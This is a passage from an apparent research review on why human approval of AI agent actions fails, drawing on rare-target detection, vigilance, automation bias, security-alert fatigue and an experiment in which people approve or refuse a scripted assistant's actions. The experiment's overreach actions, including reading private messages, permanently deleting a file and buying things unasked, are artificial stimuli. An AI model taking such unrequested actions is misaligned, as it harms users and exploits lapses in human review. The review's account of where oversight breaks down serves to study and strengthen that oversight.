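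Still, the slip of the finger may matter more for approval requests than for mammograms. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in their experiment answered in under three seconds on average. A developer who approves one-line commands in quick succession probably works at a pace closer to that of the experiment. An approved command can also start immediately, so a user who realises the mistake a second later may be able to stop a long computation but not recover a deleted file.

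### What people learn from their answers

The low-prevalence effect depends partly on whether people get feedback on their answers. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for the letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who were told after each trial whether they were right had a higher miss rate when targets were less common. Among the 98 people who got no feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms when targets were less common.

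That second result fits prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rarer. For instance, when blue dots become scarce, people start to call purplish dots blue. A reviewer who behaved like this would start to refuse ordinary commands during a long run of harmless requests.

*How one block of trials influences the next* reports similar results for pictures of skin lesions, using a large online sample. With feedback, people became more reluctant to report rare lesions. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, with a slight reversal that was not statistically significant. People who received feedback during a block of rare targets stayed reluctant in the next block, after the feedback had stopped.

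*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that the low-prevalence effect also appears without feedback when people know the base rate. In one experiment by Trueblood and colleagues, telling novices and experts the prevalence before each block was enough to produce the effect. The radiologists in the mammography experiment also knew from years of practice how rarely they would find a cancer.

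People can also find more rare targets when they wrongly believe they have been missing them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, describes an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. This made them more willing to report a target, and they found more of the rare ones.

The immediate feedback on approval requests rewards approval and makes refusals look like mistakes. When a user approves a harmless command, the task moves forward. If they refuse it, the agent may have to find another way, and the user notices the delay. But if they approve a command that deletes a branch someone needs, there may be no sign of trouble until a colleague looks for the branch the following week. None of these experiments used feedback this lopsided, but it would probably make users more lenient than accurate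 feedback would. Even without it, users may become lenient if they know that the agent's requests have nearly always been harmless.

Accurate feedback would not solve the problem on its own, since in the laboratory it usually makes people more lenient when targets are rare. It is also hard to provide. *When experience does not promote expertise*, on security professionals who fail to detect rare fake identity documents, points out that if someone already knew which documents were fake, there would be no need for a human screener. Checking documents resembles approval more closely than searching a picture does, because the screener must accept or refuse each one. Professional experience did not protect the screeners from the effect, and feedback shifted people's cut-offs when fakes were rare.

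### Long watches

The experiments so far mostly compare rare targets with common ones. Researchers have also studied whether people detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, a classic example, an observer watches a pointer move round in regular steps and reports an occasional double step. The double step is brief, so an observer whose attention lapses for a moment can miss it.

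*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An approval request is like the image because the agent waits for an answer, so a short lapse in attention only causes a delay. Claude Code's auto mode is more like the clock test. Actions run without waiting for the user, so someone watching them has to notice a bad one in time to interrupt it.

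There are two main explanations for the vigilance decrement. On the depletion account, sustained watching is demanding and uses up a limited mental resource. On the underload account, it demands too little, so people get bored and think about something else. A reviewer whose performance is declining would need rest under the first explanation, but might need more to do under the second. Turan's capacity model is compatible with both, since it specifies how fast a reviewer's reliability falls but not why.

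The rare-target experiments provide only weak evidence that exhaustion matters. Fleck and Mitroff's session lasted about 80 minutes, and participants could rest after every 200 trials. Half of them did the long low-prevalence block first and half did it last, and the order made no systematic difference. In the mammography experiment, radiologists read 100 cases in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than they had in the clinic. Neither experiment compared early and late trials in a way that would reveal a steady decline, and both sessions were much shorter than a working day.

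Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested an explanation closer to the underload account. They analysed data from 60 people who each completed 1,420 online searches for a T among Ls. The target appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They got no feedback on accuracy, so they couldn't infer from a mistake that their mind must have wandered.

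People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in the majority of their analyses Dewis and colleagues attribute most of the low-prevalence effect to this. For displays with a target, removing mind wandering from a statistical model made its predictions of accuracy much worse, but removing prevalence did not.

But that comparison is stronger evidence that people miss targets when their minds wander than that rare targets make their minds wander. The best-supported model for those displays included no link between prevalence and mind wandering. The researchers also asked people about mind wandering rather than causing it, so something else, such as low motivation, could have produced both the wandering and the misses.

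Mind wandering also can't explain why people answered "no target" faster when targets were rare, because they answered more slowly when their minds were wandering. A lower quitting threshold may still be needed to explain the faster answers.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends watching for shorter reviews. These could reveal a reviewer who clicks too quickly, but a distracted reviewer may take longer over each request and look careful in the log.

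None of these results shows how long a session of approvals can safely last. Even airports, which have employed people to watch for rare threats for decades, set limits with little clear justification. US screeners, for example, have worked at the X-ray machine for up to 30 minutes at a time, and the origin of that limit is unclear. In 2020, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 60-minute sessions in "Why stop after 20 min?", which is part of the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

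### Reliance on automation

A reviewer of an agent's actions also judges a machine that is usually right. When a system has worked well for a long time, people check it less, which automation researchers call complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A complacent developer wouldn't look closely at an agent's command, while one with automation bias might read it but trust the agent's description over their own doubts.

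*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarises two conditions that make complacency worse, drawing on earlier work that includes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. One is a heavy workload, especially when the operator has other tasks at the same time. The other is constant reliability, since operators check a system less when its performance is constant than when it varies.

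Coding agents can easily create both conditions. Users will often work on something else while an agent runs, so each request interrupts another task. If only 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a user may see hundreds of harmless ones in a row. A better agent would make those runs longer, leaving users with less reason to check and less practice at recognising a harmful request.

Experiments on monitoring are an imperfect match for agent approval. In many monitoring jobs, the system keeps running if the operator stops checking. With an approval request, the agent can't continue until the user answers. But the user can click without reading the request carefully or leaving their other task for long.

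The underload account and the complacency research can both be right about different users, even though the problem is too little work in the first and too much in the second. A developer who only waits for the agent may get bored and stop paying attention, while one who does other work in the meantime has less attention to spare for the request. Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to the operator's workload, which they would estimate from the operating conditions of, for example, a submarine. They hypothesize that such conditions predict how well people review, but this is still to be tested.

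The agent's description of a command is another source of bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who receives a request headed "Run the test suite" sees the agent's interpretation first and then has to find a reason to disagree with it.

### Repeated warnings

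Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus repeated without consequence. A habituated person may stop taking in a warning's content without judging that the warning is probably false.

Conklin and colleagues cite hospital studies in which between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. An intensive care nurse could face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Staff in such conditions responded more slowly to real events, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect.

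The upper figure is close to the 99.5% of requests that are harmless in the invented agent session, but the easiest response differs between the two situations. A nurse has to stop what they are doing and go to the patient when an alarm sounds, so ignoring it or arriving late saves effort. An approval request stops the user's own task until they answer, and approving it is the easiest way to continue. Fatigue can therefore make nurses respond slowly, while it could make users approve requests very quickly, which would look like efficiency if response time were the measure.

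People can also learn to ignore warnings that are correct. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose display mixes signs of an intrusion with notices about outdated printer software. The crew can't fix some of the faults at sea, and others have been there since the system was installed and never clear. The scenario is an illustration rather than an experiment, but approval requests have a similar weakness. The user has to go through the same approval step whether a request is to delete a colleague's branch or appears only because no rule covers a command.

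## Evidence from security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that examines security alerts and decides which need a response. Nearly all of these alerts are harmless, as are nearly all of an agent's approval requests, but SOC analysts review alerts all day as their main job. Researchers have often asked analysts about alert fatigue but have rarely counted the attacks that analysts miss.

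### From detection rule to escalation

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) centres on "impossible travel" alerts, which a detection rule raises when an account signs in from two places too far apart for anyone to travel between them in the time between sign-ins. In the paper's example, an employee's account signs in from Seattle and then from Moscow less than two hours later.

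In a large SOC, the alert joins a central queue with others from laptops, servers and network equipment. Ndichu and colleagues describe three levels of staff. First-level analysts triage the alerts, checking each one quickly to decide whether it needs a closer look. Second-level analysts investigate the incidents that the first level escalates. Third-level analysts do forensic work and hunt for attackers that no alert has revealed.

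In Layman and Roden's version, the first analyst sees the two cities, the number of successful and failed logins from each, the type of internet provider, the time between the logins, and the estimated likelihood that the employee used a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN routes traffic through another location, so someone in Seattle can appear to be in Moscow. For this alert, the estimate is 0% and both connections came through ordinary telecom providers, so the usual innocent explanations are less likely.

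A working analyst can look further. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts first judge whether an alert is relevant, then check for related signals, gather context from other records, and weigh the evidence of a break-in. With the Moscow login, an analyst might check whether other accounts had signed in from the same address. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. First-level staff also adjust rules that produce too many false positives, while senior staff contain attacks and remove intruders.

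Designers deliberately make detection rules over-sensitive. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, explain that much detection software compares network activity with the signatures of known attacks. An attacker can avoid an exact match by altering the code slightly, so the software flags anything that resembles a signature. Attackers add to the false positives by making malicious code look like normal traffic.

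Analysts get little feedback. They may never hear what happened to an alert after passing it to another team, and a successful attack may leave no trace. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert can therefore go on believing the decision was right. Similarly, a developer who wrongly approves the deletion of a branch may not learn of the mistake until someone needs the branch.

### Experiments with simulated alerts

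Layman and Roden recruited 52 volunteers through a university's computing mailing lists, its IT security office and two computer security courses, and excluded one who failed an attention check. The participants played junior analysts and escalated or dismissed each of 50 impossible-travel alarms, with a guidebook at hand. For one group 25 of the alarms were true, and for the other only 7. No participant knew the proportion or received feedback during the main task.

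| Result | 25 of 50 alarms true | 7 of 50 alarms true |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Escalations that were correct, mean | 80% | 42% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in correct escalations and time taken were statistically significant, but the difference in true alarms caught was not. Layman and Roden concluded that more false alarms make analysts slower and less precise, but have not been shown to make them miss more attacks.

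The second group's escalations were less precise, however, mainly because it had more false alarms to judge. Someone in the first group who caught 78% of the true alarms and whose escalations were 80% correct would have escalated about 20% of the false alarms. If they had judged the second set in the same way, about 39% of their escalations would have been correct, which is between the second group's median and its mean. Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to intrusion detectors.

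The extra time is harder to dismiss. The second group took an average of 21 seconds per alarm, and the first took 16. The second group may have had to think harder because they saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. But false alarms may also take longer to judge than true ones, in which case anyone would have been slower on the second group's alarms. Layman and Roden left the comparison of true and false alarms for later work.

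The results also don't rule out more misses. Each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms, so one miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points, and the average score did fall, from 78% to 69%. With about 25 people in each group, a real fall of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Escalating also carried no penalty, because everyone received the same course credit or raffle entry whatever they did. One participant admitted they had "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Developers who refuse an agent's command delay their own work, so they may be less cautious.

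Layman and Roden cite two earlier experiments that bear on what an analyst has to learn. Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were true and another on alarms of which 12% were true, then tested both on a set in which 32% were true. The group trained on more true alarms caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Airport screeners showed a similar effect after checking a set of bags with many threats. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that general security expertise helped people detect attacks, but knowledge of the particular network mattered more to the accuracy of their decisions.

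#### Forty minutes at the screen

Sawyer and colleagues tested whether people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. They recruited 24 people, none of them professional analysts, from an American air force base and the surrounding area, and paid them $45 each. Participants watched rows of network addresses and port numbers scroll down a screen and had to press a key within three seconds whenever a new entry matched one already in its column. The screen updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. After 15 minutes of training, six people worked under each combination of update speed and match rate for 40 minutes.

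The table shows the share of matches they detected.

| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | First 10 minutes | Second 10 | Third 10 | Last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| All participants | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

Detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped, a vigilance decrement that was statistically significant over the group as a whole. The group with frequent matches at the fast pace showed no drop, but this is weak evidence against the idea that sheer workload wears people out. Sawyer and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how detection changed over time, and the groups were tiny. At the slow pace with rare matches, six people saw only four matches each in ten minutes, so the fall from 96% to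 75% means that together they caught 18 matches instead of 23.

Pace had a larger effect than rarity. Participants caught 89% of matches at the slow pace and 66% at the fast one. Rarity made little difference at the slow pace (89% in both cases), but at the fast pace participants caught 77% of frequent matches and 56% of rare ones. This interaction between pace and rarity just missed statistical significance. If it is real, people can cope with rare signals as long as they have time to look.

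That would be mildly good news for people who review approval requests, which wait for an answer, but not for people who watch an agent run in auto mode. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial, since a program could have found the matches. They meant it to represent a new kind of attack that no program yet recognises. They also point out that real signals are probably much rarer than 5%.

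#### Attacks hidden in clerical work

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer.

This setting resembles an agent user's more than the other two do, because the participants were busy with a job when the attacks arrived. At 1%, though, each person met only three attacks, so the experiment measures average performance better than any individual's. Sawyer and Hancock found a loss of detection, while Layman and Roden did not. Layman and Roden suggest this is because true signals were rarer in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment, at 1% compared with 14% in their own. The tasks also differed in many other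 ways, so the comparison cannot locate a threshold between the two figures.

Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox": as automatic filters remove more attacks, a person becomes worse at catching those that remain. This matters for agents because the two common ways of reducing a reviewer's workload have opposite effects on how common harm is among the actions a person reviews. A well-chosen allowlist makes harm more common by removing harmless actions, while an automated reviewer that blocks harmful actions before a person sees them makes it rarer.

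Despite the paradox, such a filter can reduce the number of attacks missed. Suppose it cuts the attacks in 300 emails from 15 to 3. Even if the person then misses all three, the total is lower than before if they had been missing more than 3 of the 15, or 20%. The danger is in assuming that the person will catch the remaining attacks at the same rate as before the filter was added.

### Volume and base rates in working centres

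The figures on alert volume are less reliable than they look. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat-detection software. It says that SOC teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot deal with 67% of them, and that 83% of alerts are false positives. These figures come from an opinion survey rather than logs, and Vectra has a commercial interest in teams appearing overloaded. They show that people in SOCs feel swamped, but are poor evidence of how many real attacks are among the alerts that teams don't deal with.

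Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, which is the source of the 0.01% base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite. In the records of one large operation, they found that about one alert in 10,000 led back to a true attack. An analyst there who examined 100 alerts a day would encounter one such alert about every 100 working days. These alerts would probably arrive in clusters, since one attack can set off several rules, and the gaps between clusters would then be longer than 100 days.

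The two sources seem to disagree. If 83% of alerts are false, 17% are true, which is 1,700 times the share that Yang and colleagues linked to attacks. The organisations differ, and the survey may be wrong, but much of the gap could come from the meaning of "true", because an alert can be correct without being related to an attack.

A monitoring tool might report every morning that a payroll server runs an outdated version of Java. The report is accurate, but the company already knows and keeps the old version because its payroll program needs it. Analysts call such an alert a benign trigger, whereas a false alarm describes an event that never happened. Better detection would remove false alarms but not benign triggers, because a benign trigger comes from a rule that worked as intended.

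Most approval requests resemble benign triggers, because the request is correct and the user has no reason to object. Making the trigger more accurate would accomplish little unless it also took account of what the user wants.

The low base rate also means that an analyst needs strong evidence to judge an alert real. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a neutral cut-off is right only if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. SOC analysts can partly get around this by looking for more evidence when they are unsure. Each further check raises *d'* for that alert but takes time from the rest of the queue.

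### Alerts that analysts learn to close

Analysts who see the same benign trigger every day stop investigating it. Conklin and colleagues, citing interview research by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, among others, describe this as rational because analysts learn which classes of alert have a harmless local explanation. On this account, alert fatigue partly reflects knowledge, and an analyst who takes two seconds to close a Java alert they know is harmless is doing the job better than a newcomer who spends half an hour on it.

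Analysts who judge alerts as a class can miss the single alert that comes from an attack. Suppose that a company's sales staff use a VPN and set off the impossible-travel rule several times a week. Analysts learn to close alerts about sales accounts because all of them so far have been harmless. If a thief then signs in with a salesperson's password through the same VPN service, the alert looks like all the others.

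Ndichu and colleagues list three ways analysts cope with a long run of uninformative alerts. They suppress whole categories, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity score that a tool supplies. In each case, analysts save work by applying a general rule instead of examining each alert. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid scrutiny, for instance by keeping every step of an attack at medium severity.

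A suppression can also outlast the reason for it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions written to silence false positives accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules. An analyst's habit of closing an alert ends when that analyst leaves, but if the habit has been written into an exclusion, later analysts never see the alert and have no chance to question it.

This evidence favours the rational and learned explanations of a high miss rate over exhaustion, but only weakly, because most of it is analysts' own accounts of their work. Someone who skips alerts because they are tired may well say later that they were relying on experience. Interviews can show that analysts have good reasons to ignore many alerts, but not how often those reasons explain a missed attack.

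### Accuracy over a shift

The claim at the heart of alert fatigue is that analysts get worse as alerts accumulate. Ndichu and colleagues give it a formal definition. If *Q*(*t*) is the accuracy of an analyst's classifications after *t* hours of a shift, the loss of quality is

Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*).

They treat alert fatigue as present when this loss, the share of uninvestigated alerts, or the false positive rate exceeds a tolerance that each site sets.

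The evidence cited for a fall in quality is analysts' own perceptions, from the study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, and practitioners' reports. Neither gives a value for Δ*Q*. Overall accuracy, like the approval rate, is a poor measure of quality when harm is rare. An analyst who closes every alert unread could be 99.99% accurate in every hour of the shift, and the formula would show no fatigue. Measuring the miss rate separately, hour by hour, would avoid this problem.

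That is hard to do with natural attacks. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a researcher would need about a million alerts to collect 100 real ones, and would also have to know which attacks the analysts had missed. Professional analysts are scarce too, which is why Layman and Roden relied on university volunteers. When Roden and Layman (2020) released their alarm data and test software, they observed in *Cry Wolf* that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance.

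Later reviews suggest that the gap remains. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a systematic review by Vielberth and colleagues, who found SOC research fragmented and often dependent on interviews or isolated case studies. Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence in 87 studies of automated alert screening and found that only a small part came from production systems or the field. For instance, most of the research on grouping related alerts into a single incident used public benchmarks or simulations.

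Of the experiments described above, only that of Sawyer and colleagues reports how detection changed over time, and it lasted 40 minutes. Layman and Roden timed each decision and found that people sped up, but could not tell whether the participants had learned the task or grown tired of it. The literature offers a definition of alert fatigue and plenty of testimony, but almost no measurements of detection over a whole shift of real alerts, with trained staff and known attacks. SOC research therefore can't supply values for the slope and floor assumed in Turan's model of a reviewer with limited capacity.

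A SOC could produce such a curve by planting simulated attacks at random hours, as Evans and colleagues planted mammograms among a clinic's ordinary cases. The analysts would need to know that tests happen but not when. If the SOC planted a total of 20 attacks in the first two hours of shifts and 20 in the last two, spread over many shifts, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% would probably show up. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would require several hundred attacks in each period.

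### Language models in triage

SOCs have begun to use large language models, partly to reduce analysts' workload. Singh and colleagues provide the longest record of how analysts use one. From May 2023 to March 2024, they collected 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, which monitors other firms' networks, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 while working. More than half of the analysts did first-level triage, and all but three had three to five years of experience.

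The analysts wanted help with a command in 31% of the questions, most often to learn what it did. Another 22% concerned the wording of reports and messages, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Most conversations were short. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the high-stakes decisions themselves.

The set-up made that outcome likely. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, so it could not investigate alerts on its own, and company policy barred analysts from including confidential data in their questions. Participation was voluntary and uneven. One analyst submitted about 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in the lowest category of use.

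The study did not measure missed attacks or the speed of triage. The researchers categorised the questions but did not systematically assess the answers, and they had no record of whether an analyst's final decision was right. The durations they report run from the first question in a conversation to the last, including interruptions. More frequent use over the ten months shows that some analysts found the model helpful, but not that they caught more attacks. The study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

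Even these experienced security staff, who had time to investigate, most often asked what a command does. An agent's user has to answer the same question about the raw command in an approval request, often with less training and while thinking about something else.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on the deployment of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites a study in which Kramer and colleagues had 18 analysts assess summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Those that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were more readable and consistent. Omissions are the worse fault for a reviewer, who may become suspicious of a false statement and check it but has no statement to check when a detail is missing.

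Practitioners make much the same distinction. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in a range of SOC roles. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Their main worry was that analysts would rely on the models too much. The interviews don't test whether this worry is justified.

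Some systems now deliver verdicts on alerts instead of only assisting analysts. In Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a language model receives an alert and an overview of the logs, then selects which searches to run. A second call to the same model summarises the results. A third classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or returns the case for one more round. The verdicts were significantly more accurate than those the same model produced without this procedure.

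The test used one invented alert with the text "Suspicious behaviour" and two half-hour stretches of logs, one recorded during an attack and one outside it. Eilertsen and colleagues ran it many times with four small or inexpensive models, without human analysts. The results show that structured searches help such models read logs, but not how the procedure would perform on a real queue, where even a 1% rate of wrong "malicious" verdicts would produce about 100 wrong verdicts for every alert linked to an attack.

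*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses simulated analysts to study how displaying a detector's confidence affects decisions. One analyst escalates an alert when the detector's score is at least 0.5. A second, who trusts the display too much, escalates only at 0.7 or above. A third sees corrected probabilities and escalates from about 0.09, the best threshold if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

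Chowdhury and Tanvir report that the misleading display increases missed attacks. This result was almost inevitable, because an analyst who requires a higher score from the same detector will miss at least as many attacks. It remains unknown whether a real analyst would raise the required score from 0.5 to 0.7 after seeing such a display. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a protocol for testing this with people.

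The best-controlled evidence may be a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot. Ndichu and colleagues group it with vendor and preprint evidence rather than with the peer-reviewed field tests that involved analysts. An independent trial that planted attacks and counted how many were missed, with and without a model's help, would be more informative than another survey of usage.

When a model investigates alerts, the analyst takes on the new job of reviewing its work. Conklin and colleagues describe analysts who are expected to review both the model's conclusion and its step-by-step reasoning, though these arrive faster than anyone can read them. The analyst then approves a verdict instead of forming one, much as a user approves an agent's actions. Singh and colleagues recommend that assistants show evidence rather than recommendations, which would still leave the analyst a judgment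 to make.

### The analyst's job and the agent user's

How far this evidence applies to approval requests depends on how reviewing them differs from triaging security alerts. Some differences make the evidence more applicable, and others make it less so.

| | SOC analyst | User of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained to recognise attacks | Often an expert in the task, but not in security |
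| Timing | Usually examines an event after it has happened | Decides before the action runs |
| Other work | Alerts are the job | The request interrupts another task |
| Means of checking | Logs, related alerts, colleagues | Mostly the request itself, unless the user stops to investigate |
| Answers available | Close, investigate further, or escalate | Allow or refuse, sometimes with a comment or a rule for next time |
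| If nobody responds | The alert stays in the queue and an attack continues | The agent waits and nothing happens |
| Knowledge of what should happen | Has to infer what the employee intended | Set the task and knows its purpose |

Security analysts have better tools for checking alerts than users have for checking an agent's actions. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people who could not verify an alarm from the information in front of them tended to either obey every alarm or ignore every one, because that was at least efficient. A user who gets a one-line approval request is in much the same position.

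An analyst in doubt can also escalate, which takes little effort and passes a hard case to someone better placed to decide. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment often escalated. A developer reviewing an agent's actions usually has nobody to escalate to, so the only cautious answer is "no".

Interruptions and rare signals may do different kinds of harm. Sawyer (2015) varied both in a series of experiments that included a cyberattack task. People were more accurate when signals were more frequent, and they tended to respond more slowly when they had more tasks at once. A slow response matters a great deal to an analyst, since the intruder may already be inside. It matters less when a user is approving an agent's action, because the agent does nothing until the user answers.

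When a SOC receives more alerts than it can handle, the unreviewed alerts form a backlog that a manager can count. An AI agent waits for an answer to each request before taking its next step, so its user has no such backlog. An overloaded user instead approves requests quickly, grants broader permissions or switches to automatic approval, and a company that looked only for unanswered requests would miss the overload.

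The agent's user already has context that a security analyst has to find. An analyst who sees the login from Moscow has to work out whether the employee is travelling, while the person who told an agent to "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant. In Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's experiment, this kind of local knowledge mattered more than general expertise. An approval request that listed the branches and their other users would let the person apply what they know without security training.

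## Experiments in which people approve or refuse agent actions

An agent's user knows the task, which should help them notice actions that go beyond it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how often people refuse such actions, and whether setting rules in advance protects them better than answering each request. This is the most direct experimental evidence on approval requests so far, because Yan wrote the agent's actions and so knew which were overreach.

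### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry and analysed the answers of 113 of them. Each person supervised a scripted AI assistant through a simulated day, and the study took about 11 minutes. The assistant sorted the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, were overreach.

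Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval** (34 people). The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). An automated reviewer let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant. Yan had a Claude model make these decisions once, before the study, so they were the same for everyone. The ten included all seven overreach actions.
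- **Standing rules** (35 people). Before the day began, the participant set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions belonged to no category and ran without a request.

| Result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
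|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when a request appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and requests | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead, and the rate under per-action approval was 94.1%.

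The results didn't support Yan's prediction that rules would save time. The rules group spent about 98 seconds answering requests and 31 setting rules, 13 seconds less in total than under per-action approval. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people set the rules only once.

The automated reviewer in this experiment removed eight harmless requests and no overreach, which raised the share of requests that were overreach from 39% to 70%. A real automated reviewer would also let some overreach run. Yan had also told the participants who had this reviewer that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. The higher share of overreach and this notice should both have made them more suspicious, and they did take longer over each request, at 12 seconds instead of 8. But they refused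 no more of the overreach than people who saw every request. The session was probably too short for a lighter workload to help.

### Seven actions of unequal weight

The approval rates varied widely between actions. The table gives the share of people who approved each one when a request appeared.

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
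| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Most people approved the assistant's call to the airport, and it is hard to say they were wrong. Yan classified any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if it could do no damage. Someone who approved the travel insurance may simply have wanted it. Without the airport call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the order of the three groups stays the same.

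The permanent deletion and the private messages are more worrying. More than a third of people under per-action approval allowed each action, although the request described it in plain language. They were only minutes into the session, so they can't have had much approval fatigue. But the messages, files and money were imaginary, and people might guard their real messages more closely.

Under per-action approval, people refused 59.6% of overreaching actions and 5.9% of necessary ones, which gives a *d'* of about 1.8 and a cut-off of about 0.66. If the two errors were equally bad, the best cut-off for this mix of actions would be about 0.25. Participants therefore approved actions too readily even by that standard, if Yan's labels match what they wanted.

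### Why people chose "ask"

The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions in total. Most of the actions that went ahead did so because a person approved them.

| What the rule did | Overreach actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask" sent the action to the user | 199 | The user approved 133 and refused 66 |
| "Allow" let the action run | 15 | All 15 ran |
| "Never" blocked the action | 31 | None ran |

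Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. One reason is that the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, while an "allow" rule would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass.

Participants' earlier answers support this explanation for many of the rules. Before the simulated day, Yan gave everyone two examples from each category and asked whether to allow the action, have the assistant ask first, or never allow it. In the rules group, people gave different answers to the two examples in 66 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. In another 52 cases they wanted the assistant to ask about both examples, and 51 became "ask" rules. The remaining 10 "ask" rules came from people who had said "allow" twice or "never" twice, and so seemed to have a firm view.

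Broad categories are only part of the explanation, however. Both private-data actions that day were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would do later, and a person who can't foresee the cases may reasonably want to decide when they arise. But the benefit of waiting depends on how well they decide then.

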